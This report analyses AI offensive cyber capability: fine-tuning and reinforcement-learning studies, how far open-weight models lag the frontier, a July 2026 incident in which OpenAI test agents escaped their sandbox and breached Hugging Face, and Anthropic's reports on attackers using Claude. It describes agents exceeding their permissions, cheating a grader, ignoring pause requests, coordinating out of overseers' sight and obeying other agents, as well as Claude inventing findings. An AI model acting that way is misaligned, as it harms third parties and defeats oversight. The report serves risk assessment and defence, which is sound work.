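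The researchers trained the model on 264 CTFs with reinforcement learning, then tested it on professional-level CTFs that were not in its training data and on five cyber ranges, four of which they rated easy. They compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", its label for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

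Training raised the score on professional CTFs by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Copying successful runs from a stronger OpenAI model didn't help, and none of the additional methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. In biology, much of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. But gpt-oss had never refused a task in the hacking tests. The trained model made no attempt to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent. In most of the remaining failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, guessed at answers or abandoned promising approaches too soon, which had little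 to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so extra practice on hacking corrected few of these problems.

The researchers also estimated how far retrying could go. They fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single try succeeds and α reflects how similar the tries are. With α equal to 1, the tries are independent. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75 percent of the professional CTFs. Suppose, for illustration, that p were 20 percent. Seven independent tries would then be enough, so 367 actual tries would be worth only six or seven independent ones. Differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same flattening. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers could make that many tries on their own copies of software, but that the number would probably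 deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that releasing the model added little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for hacking than for biology. The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology, so the study doesn't show whether the release gave hackers a better open-weight model than they already had. The ranges were too hard to reveal a small improvement. The practice tasks included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and the scaffolds were simple, although the paper cites Incalmo and EnIGMA as evidence that better ones help.

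METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for rating a model "High", so outsiders cannot tell how large a gain would have changed the result. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, it did not cover a company heavily retraining the model for its own purposes and then releasing the new weights for others to build on.

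### What copying successful runs adds

Academic and industry researchers have reported much larger gains from smaller budgets. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 9,464 simulated runs that other models had written using public accounts of solved CTFs. Every run ended with the correct flag, though many contained false starts. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only 486 successful runs, but these came from working exercises. Both studies trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on the same 323 tasks from InterCode CTF, the New York University contest and Cybench. The table shows the percentage solved in a single run.

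| Model size, in parameters | Before training | After 486 real runs (CTF-Dojo) | After 9,464 simulated runs (Cyber-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| 14 billion | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| 32 billion | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

The largest model solved 71 tasks before training, 103 after training on the 486 real runs, and 108 after training on a set of simulated runs nearly 20 times larger. The five-task difference is too small to matter, so the two sets helped this model about equally. The two smaller models gained clearly more from the larger set. In the CTF-Dojo study, the largest model's score also rose almost in proportion to the number of real runs, with no sign of levelling off by 486.

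About half of the largest model's gain came from the school-level tasks in InterCode. On the harder tasks from the other two sets, it still failed more than 85 percent of the time after either kind of training. Its performance ended up close to that of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger open-weight model that solved 30.3 percent of the tasks without special training. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had also produced all the simulated runs and some of the real ones. Training on those runs therefore gave a small model roughly the ability of a large one that anyone could already download. That makes attacks cheaper but does little to raise the best performance available to an attacker.

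The contrast with gpt-oss probably arises because the Qwen3 models had more to learn about working as agents, while gpt-oss had already had extensive training of that kind. One result in the *Cyber-Zero* paper fits this explanation especially well. A 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering solved essentially none of the tasks at first and 16.7 percent after further training. It more likely learned to use the scaffold than acquired all that security knowledge from scratch. *CyberForge* (2026) provides more direct evidence from another set of security tasks. Fine-tuned models adopted their teachers' habits of finishing a piece of work and checking it, and one model's malformed answers fell from 38 to two after it copied one teacher and to none after it copied another.

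Training a model to copy successful runs can also teach it bad habits. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo accepts any run that produced the flag, whatever path it took. In their own records, 16.2 percent of flags came without an attack or sound reasoning. At that rate, nearly 80 of CTF-Dojo's 486 runs would teach the model shortcuts. They also cite an earlier figure of 11.6 percentage points for CTF-Dojo's largest gain, which is 9.9 in the current version of the CTF-Dojo paper.

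### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

The clearest 2026 result concerns one narrow skill, turning a limited account on a Linux machine into full control of it. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) taught this skill to a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to copy a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then used reinforcement learning. They tested each model ten times on each of 12 scenarios and counted a run as successful if it gained full control within 20 calls to the model.

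| Model | Success within 20 calls | Computing cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | 0.41 cents |
| Qwen3 4B after copying | 79.2% | 0.27 cents |
| Qwen3 4B after copying and reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 0.21 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | 1.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% | 0.47 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 17.6 cents |

Copying improved the model more than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning removed many of the remaining failures. On two of the scenarios where reinforcement learning helped most, the earlier model had run out of calls before finishing, so at least part of the benefit was greater efficiency. With only five calls, the trained model succeeded 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Training also made the model less dependent on its instructions. When the researchers replaced a detailed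 prompt with a minimal one, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1 to 21.7 percent, while the trained model's stayed between 88 and 92 percent with every prompt.

The training cost about $121, but it did not transfer well to a new kind of weakness. The practice tasks excluded one family of weaknesses, and the trained model succeeded on it in two of ten runs. Gemma 4 31B, which received none of this training, succeeded in all ten. The trained model's overall score of 93.3 percent therefore depends on how many of the test scenarios come from familiar families. If half had come from unfamiliar ones, and the model had succeeded on those at the same 20 percent rate, its score would have been about 60 percent. Longer training made this problem worse. Success on new practice machines fell from its peak, while success on the machines used for training stayed high.

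Other studies of reinforcement learning provide less complete evidence. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that solved eight of 33 AutoPenBench tasks (24.2 percent) and six of 40 Cybench tasks (15.0 percent). The larger open-weight models in the CyberEvolver study averaged 32.4 percent on AutoPenBench in one run without such training, though with a different scaffold. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a 14-billion-parameter planning model that, after reinforcement learning, improved subtask completion in three agent systems by an average of 47.5 percent. *Mastermind* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to reproducing known software flaws, with feedback on partial progress.

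Reinforcement learning has trouble with tasks that the model almost never solves. A common version compares several runs at the same task and reinforces the ones that did better than average. If every run fails, there is nothing to compare, and *FailForge* (2026) notes that such groups provide no useful training signal. For a group of ten independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one success and one failure is

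1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

where p is the chance that one run succeeds. This comes to 65 percent when p is 10 percent, 10 percent when p is 1 percent, and only 1 percent when p is one in a thousand. The survey identifies the rarity of successful attacks in realistic environments as the main obstacle to this kind of training. Partial credit can help, but someone has to find a reliable way to measure progress through an attack. Reinforcement learning is therefore best at making an occasional success dependable, and an attacker facing a network that the model never breaks into would get little from it.

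### Failed runs as training material

No published hacking study appears to have trained a model on failed runs and measured what they added. Cyber-Zero comes closest because its runs include mistakes, but every run eventually succeeds. Reinforcement learning contrasts failed runs with successful ones, but this only marks a run as bad without identifying the mistake or a better action.

Research on other kinds of agents shows that failed runs can be useful for training. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) converts failed web and tool-use runs into training data, since a run that misses one goal may correctly demonstrate how to reach another. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) looks for helpful steps inside failed runs by stronger models. *FailForge* takes programming tasks that an agent has failed repeatedly, uses a diagnosis of the failures to produce a new, successful run,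 and trains the model to copy that run rather than the failed ones.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to hacking. *FailForge* reports that individual mistakes are hard to identify in long programming tasks because the agent learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. Long attacks have the same problem. CyberEvolver shows that a model can get useful information from failed hacking runs when it rewrites a scaffold, so training could plausibly use such information too. But a threat model that assumes attackers can already turn thousands of failures into better weights would go beyond the evidence.

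### Who can train a model

Developers can decline to offer fine-tuning for a closed model, but they cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users can fine-tune open-weight models for harmful purposes or undo their safety training.

Many open-weight models seldom refuse hacking tasks, so removing refusals matters less for hacking than this warning might suggest. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss seldom refused such tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused in the Cybench tests of *Beyond Success Rate*.

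Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The Vienna researchers' trained model takes up 8 gigabytes and runs on a single consumer graphics card. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Training a model takes more memory than running it. A lone criminal can afford to train a small model, but training the strongest open-weight models takes an organisation with money and specialists. However, only one such organisation needs to train a model if it then publishes or leaks the result.

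Evaluators have not agreed on how to account for this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A disappointing result like OpenAI's may mean that the model has little left to gain from training, or that the testers trained it badly.

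### Training now or waiting for the next release

An attacker who doesn't train a model can download a better one later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

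The estimate is uncertain in both directions. AISI regards the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The other open-weight model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its setup slightly underestimates them. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

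The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, had averaged 11. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench. No publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one by the end of 2025.

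Kimi K3 remained well behind the best closed models. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps in The Last Ones. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading US models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The two Astra models have since extended the closed models' lead, according to AISI's December results on Zero Energy. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach the Astra models' level by about the middle of 2027, but AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether they will match the largest recent jumps.

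For an attacker who wants the greatest general ability, waiting for better open-weight models has so far worked better than training existing ones. After training in 2025, the 32-billion-parameter models in both CTF studies solved 17.5 percent of Cybench. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* reported 76.1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a plain agent and no special training. The models, scaffolds and budgets differ, but the gap is several times larger than the 12.5 points that training had added. General progress in agents can also, without any effort from the attacker, reduce the failures that OpenAI could not train out of gpt-oss, such as abandoning good approaches and managing time badly.

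By AISI's figures, fine-tuning would have to make an open-weight model's cyber time horizon 1.8 times as long to close a four-month lag behind the closed frontier, and 2.8 times as long to close a seven-month lag. This assumes that the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The published training studies do not show whether fine-tuning can lengthen horizons this much, because they report percentage scores on fixed sets of tasks, not time horizons.

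Fine-tuning makes more sense for an attacker who repeats one kind of task very often and wants a small model on private hardware. Even then, the saving depends on which model the attacker would otherwise use. Normann and colleagues calculate that their training pays for itself after roughly 700 successes compared with Claude Opus 4.7. By the same method, it would take about 47,000 successes compared with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which succeeds more often and is also open-weight.

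An attacker can also wait for a better model and then train it. The gpt-oss result suggests that the attacker's training adds less when the developer has already trained the model thoroughly, and developers have begun to include hacking in their own training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a general-purpose model to reproduce vulnerabilities in real software. When the developer of such a model publishes its weights, attackers get the benefit of fine-tuning without doing it themselves.

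## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

Training can also change how long a model persists and how it works with other agents, separately from its hacking skill. OpenAI had trained an internal research model for both persistence and collaboration. In July 2026, it was the main model behind an intrusion that no human had directed. Agents under test left their isolated environment and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

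The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its technical report on the incident identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release.

### From a note in May to a breach in July

| Date in 2026 | Event |
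|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, partly by using information from such notes |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team lets the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which erases the notes |
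| 8 July | After testing resumes, agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access inside OpenAI, and an alert starts an investigation |
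| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The incident is rare evidence from a live target, since most published experiments used practice systems.

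The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already obtained correct answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would reject them. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which had no effect on their scores. Without a reliable verifier, an attacker may give up too early or, like these agents, continue long after it has what it needs.

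The best figures on scale come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, so only a small minority took part.

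The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on activity from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 records of runs, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The model made errors that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the runs that produced them, and estimated from this that their records covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The counts are therefore probably about right, but conclusions about the agents' reasoning depend more on the model's error-prone analysis.

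### Many runs with one memory

Running many attempts in parallel let the agents search broadly, as in a retry-and-search loop. Runs in such a loop are normally isolated, but these agents could post partial results on the message board for others to continue from.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has m steps, and each of N runs has a chance q of working out any given step. If the runs are isolated, one of them has to work out every step by itself. If they share what they find, each step needs only one run to solve it:

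chance of success in isolation = 1 − (1 − q^m)^N

chance of success with sharing = (1 − (1 − q)^N)^m

If an attack has four steps and each run has a 5 percent chance of completing each step, the chance that at least one of 100 isolated runs completes the attack is 0.06 percent. If the runs share their progress, the chance rises to 98 percent. Matching that without sharing would take about 600,000 runs.

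These assumptions favour sharing because they treat the runs' chances as independent, though copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and because they ignore false or confusing notes. OpenAI describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Sharing can also do harm, as it did in the game-playing experiment in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*. It should help most when an attack consists of separate discoveries that are hard to make but easy to reuse, such as a working password.

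Agents made several discoveries of this kind during the intrusion. On 11 July, one agent obtained a credential for Hugging Face's production systems. The credential then appeared on the message board, and a separate run used it to get more credentials. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also used a credential from the board to read protected data. These discoveries entered each new agent's context as text, so they could help an agent running on a different model.

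The board was a change to the scaffold because it remained after a run ended. The agents had given themselves a shared memory that the test was supposed to withhold. They also divided up the work, with some looking for credentials and others coordinating. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that a group of limited runs can develop memory and coordination that a threat model based on single runs would miss. Pass@k would also miss this memory and coordination.

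Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, but carried on when another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents read the board and declined to take part. Such refusals give limited protection when hundreds of other agents can continue the work.

Agents were more likely to join the board on long runs and hard tasks. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each of these unsolved tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other tasks. Some of them may be impossible to solve legitimately.

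### How readily agents use each other's notes

A controlled experiment suggests that agents need little encouragement to use a shared record. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. Each agent's instructions described the store as its own and never mentioned other agents.

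With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a store that all four agents in fact shared, both partners gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 in an independent rebuild of the experiment. When each agent had a private store, they never did, as the design guaranteed, because neither agent could work out the answer alone. The informative result is that agents found and used a partner's work without knowing they had a partner.

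The models differed more in whether they left notes than in whether they used them. Claude Sonnet 5 agents wrote down their half of the calculation in only about a fifth of trials and almost never succeeded together. When the researchers put the missing half in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 trials in one version and all 50 in the other. Across all models, once an agent could see that another agent's entry existed, it read the entry in 493 of 501 trials.

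Using another agent's result is easy in an arithmetic task. The entries usually had the same names as the missing values, and an agent could use a number without judging whether its source was competent or honest. Notes about a hacking attempt are harder to interpret and more often wrong. The researchers also caution that using another agent's result does not show an intention to cooperate.

### Lessons that passed without retraining

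On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to the same OpenAI service that earlier agents had compromised. They used key material and code that the earlier agents had left in storage. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

The new agents still needed enough skill to recognise and use what they had found. That skill came from their training, but nobody had to retrain them on the earlier attack. The RAND researchers saw something similar when one model built on another's progress against the same target. OpenAI's agents did not need the earlier intruders' access to have survived, because they could use the stored material to create new credentials.

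This differs from what happened after the rebuild in early July. OpenAI had erased the notes on the board, but agents had set up a new board by the day after testing resumed. Deleting records removes particular lessons, and locking up a model's weights removes whatever that model has learned, so neither measure can replace the other. After the July discovery, OpenAI did both. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and locked down the weights of the research model's family.

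### Whether training taught the habit

The research model was trained in May and June, while the earlier message board existed. On 8 July, its agents devised another board that worked differently. They could not have learned how to do this from the erased notes if the erasure was complete, but the outside reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it was. One explanation is that training had left the model with a habit of looking for other agents and leaving them messages.

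However, agents could also have reinvented the board. The agents that left notes in May had no earlier board of this kind to learn from, as far as OpenAI has found. The size of the July test also made reinvention likely. If only one run in a thousand left a message, 10,000 runs would produce about ten, and a single message can be enough to attract others. The board's return therefore shows that agents had some inclination to leave messages, but it is little evidence of how strong that inclination was.

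OpenAI's records from training are better evidence because they follow one model over time. In a training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, as did attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. It believes the communication began when agents generalised from exercises in which they had an official collaboration tool and benefited from using it.

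Even so, two other changes during training could have contributed to the rise. The model was becoming more capable in general, and agents later in training may have found more notes left by earlier ones, in which case some of the rise would have come from those notes and not from the model's weights. OpenAI has published the trend but no comparison with a model trained without the collaboration exercises.

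The research model's 95 percent share of the participants is weaker evidence for an effect of its training than it appears, because the share also depends on how many runs each model had and how long they could continue. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not unique to the research model. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

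Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the main behaviours with public models. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, built simplified versions of four stages of the incident and ran each model 64 times per stage. In one stage, an agent with an impossible task could come across messages from other agents. GLM-5.2 reasoned about the other agents 2 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for its successor, GLM-5.3, which also often shared what it had found. Both models faced the same situation, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The result shows how much this tendency can change between releases, but not which part of the training changed it.

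All the models that Slocum and colleagues tested rarely asked other agents for help. Such requests became much more common when the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that the model had been trained to collaborate. They call this crude evidence that real training of that kind could increase unwanted coordination. The result also shows that an instruction can produce some of the same behaviour without changing the model's weights.

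The replica differed from the real incident in ways that could push the rates up or down. It had fewer services to explore, and a program imitated the other agents. For the stage about asking for help, the researchers had to guess which notes the agents would have seen, and the rate depended heavily on those notes. The small samples could also miss rare behavior. If agents asked for help in one run out of a thousand, 64 runs would have a 94 percent chance of including no such request.

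Wording had an even larger effect in the arithmetic experiment. The standard instructions told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed that clause, without changing the weights, the number of trials in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave its agents. An ordinary sentence in that prompt could have affected how many of them found the board.

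In OpenAI's own follow-up tests, the scaffold also had a large effect on how often a model attacked surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and scaffold of its public products. These early results show that how often a tendency in the weights appears may depend heavily on the scaffold, but they concern agents that stray from a task, not agents told to attack.

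A direct test would be to remove the collaboration exercises from the training data, retrain the model and run it in the same conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to have access to the models and training data, and considers such experiments helpful. The outside reviewers of this incident could not run the research model, and their remit did not include tracing its behaviour to its training. Training probably made the agents more persistent and more ready to work together, but nobody has measured by how much.

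### What a deliberate attacker would change

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion needs constant human direction or that human attention limits its pace. It expects attackers to adopt and refine groups of agents, and considers more sophisticated attacks of this kind a credible near-term threat. Google's 2026 reports on automated intrusions already describe criminals using several agents.

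A deliberate attacker could give the agents a shared memory from the start, as ordinary multi-agent scaffolds do, and tell them to use it, so the attack would not require a model that tends to find its peers. The uncertainty about training therefore matters more for predicting accidents than for judging what an attacker could do. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested no open-weight models, but the GLM models in the replica could read and answer other agents' messages.

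Scale would be harder to copy. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for several days, with more reasoning than its public products allow. At the median cost of a run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 700 agents would cost about $300,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $118,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These are only rough estimates, because the runs in the July incident differed in length and model. A government or a large criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not. Fewer agents might do nearly as well, because in the simple model above, an attack needs only enough runs for at least one agent to solve each step.

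An attacker using a company's hosted models would also face safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for its tests. OpenAI says that its product safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym activity as unsafe, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings are retrospective, and OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying the same incident. Neither safeguard would apply to privately run open-weight models, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

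Groups of agents are easy to notice. Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, an average of one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. Before the intrusion began, agents had caused an outage and set off alerts inside OpenAI. Staff investigated both, but the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not understand why the communication between agents mattered.

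Shared memory also makes detection less effective. In the earlier model of repeated attempts, the attack on a target ended once the defender shut the agent out. If a defender blocks one agent in a group, the others still have its notes and any credentials it posted. The defender has to remove the agent that set off the alarm, cancel those credentials, and close the routes the agents have found. OpenAI recommends several independent layers of protection for each security goal, so that one discovery posted on a message board is not enough to get every agent through.

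## Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude, 2025–2026

In the attacks that Anthropic has described since November 2025, people chose the targets and AI agents did much of the work, whereas OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Anthropic can see how customers use its Claude models, so its reports show in unusual detail what real attackers automate. The reports cover only attackers whom the company caught, and mostly what those attackers did with Claude.

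### GTG-1002 and the decisions people kept

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

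GTG-1002 had built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to sub-agents, combined the results and managed the move from one phase to the next. The scaffold also kept a separate record for each target, so work could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had been done. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security software, and the group's engineering went mainly into connecting them to the model. The laboratory toolkit Incalmo had supplied programs that carried out the attack steps reliably, but GTG-1002 left much more of that work to Claude.

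People chose the targets and approved the step from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At that ratio, one person could supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once, close to the number of targets in the whole campaign.

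Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but has not published the calculation. The figure also doesn't measure how much control people had over the attack. Someone who makes three decisions during an attack does very little of the work but has three chances to stop it.

### Why false successes weaken a retry loop

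Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that people stepped in at only a few points. The Verge Today quotes him describing one of these interventions as "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

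False reports make it hard for the operator of a retry-and-search loop to pick out the runs that worked. Write p for the chance that a run succeeds and e for the chance that the agent reports a failed run as a success. If the agent also reports every real success, the share of reported successes that are real is

p / (p + e(1 − p))

Assuming p is 5 percent and e is 20 percent, an agent would report about 24 successes in 100 runs, of which five would be real. That is 21 percent, and more runs would not raise the share. An operator who accepted the first reported success would therefore usually be accepting a failure.

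Automatic checks remove much of this burden. An agent can test a password by trying to log in, and GTG-1002's scaffold could confirm that an exploit had run. It is harder to check automatically whether a stolen document is secret or valuable. False reports can also do more harm in a scaffold with a long memory, because a later session may rely on access that never existed.

### What outsiders could check in 2025

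Anthropic's November report named no victims and included no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for. A critic writing as djnn asked for such traces, and readers discussed the complaint in the comments on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025). One reader noted that the group had used open-source tools rather than custom malware, and asked whether the speed of the operation mattered more. The use of open-source tools reasonably explains the lack of malware samples, but not the lack of network addresses, which Anthropic published for several groups in 2026.

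MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution to a state-sponsored group. MITRE's entry on the campaign otherwise follows Anthropic's description closely, so it adds little independent confirmation.

The best-documented form of adaptation in this case is the scaffold. There is also some direct evidence of in-context learning, since Claude tested stolen passwords, worked out which systems each one opened and used the results to decide where to go next. Anthropic hardly mentions how the agents responded to failures, so their ability to recover from a failed step is an inference. It also doesn't report how many attempts they made per target. Attacking 30 organisations in parallel served some of the same purpose as retrying, because the group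 needed only a few of the attacks to work. The report mentions no fine-tuning, and the group had no access to Claude's weights.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They excluded other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

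They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat posed by the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Multiplying these would have given a zero to anyone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The sum therefore indicates how much concern an account deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 69 percent used it to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a network. They also found that attackers seldom used models for adaptive decisions once inside. In-context learning on a live target could therefore have played only a small part in most of these cases.

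The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, or about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. From these results and the case of GTG-1002, Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers more than skill does. Orchestration here means using a scaffold to link the stages of an attack so that the model can carry them out in sequence.

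The evidence for orchestration is much more limited than the evidence about skill. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the analysis could not count it across the accounts. The main support is GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers. About 80 percent of the attackers used Claude Code, but in the closest thing to a general test, Guru and colleagues found no statistical difference in risk between people who used only agentic coding tools, only the chat interface or only the programming interface. A good scaffold may still matter a great deal, but access to an agent was evidently not enough to make someone high-risk.

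The link between work inside networks and high risk is also partly built into the score, because Guru and colleagues list moving between machines among the most heavily weighted activities. They removed skill from the score before testing whether skill correlated with the rest of it, but they report no similar correction for moving between machines.

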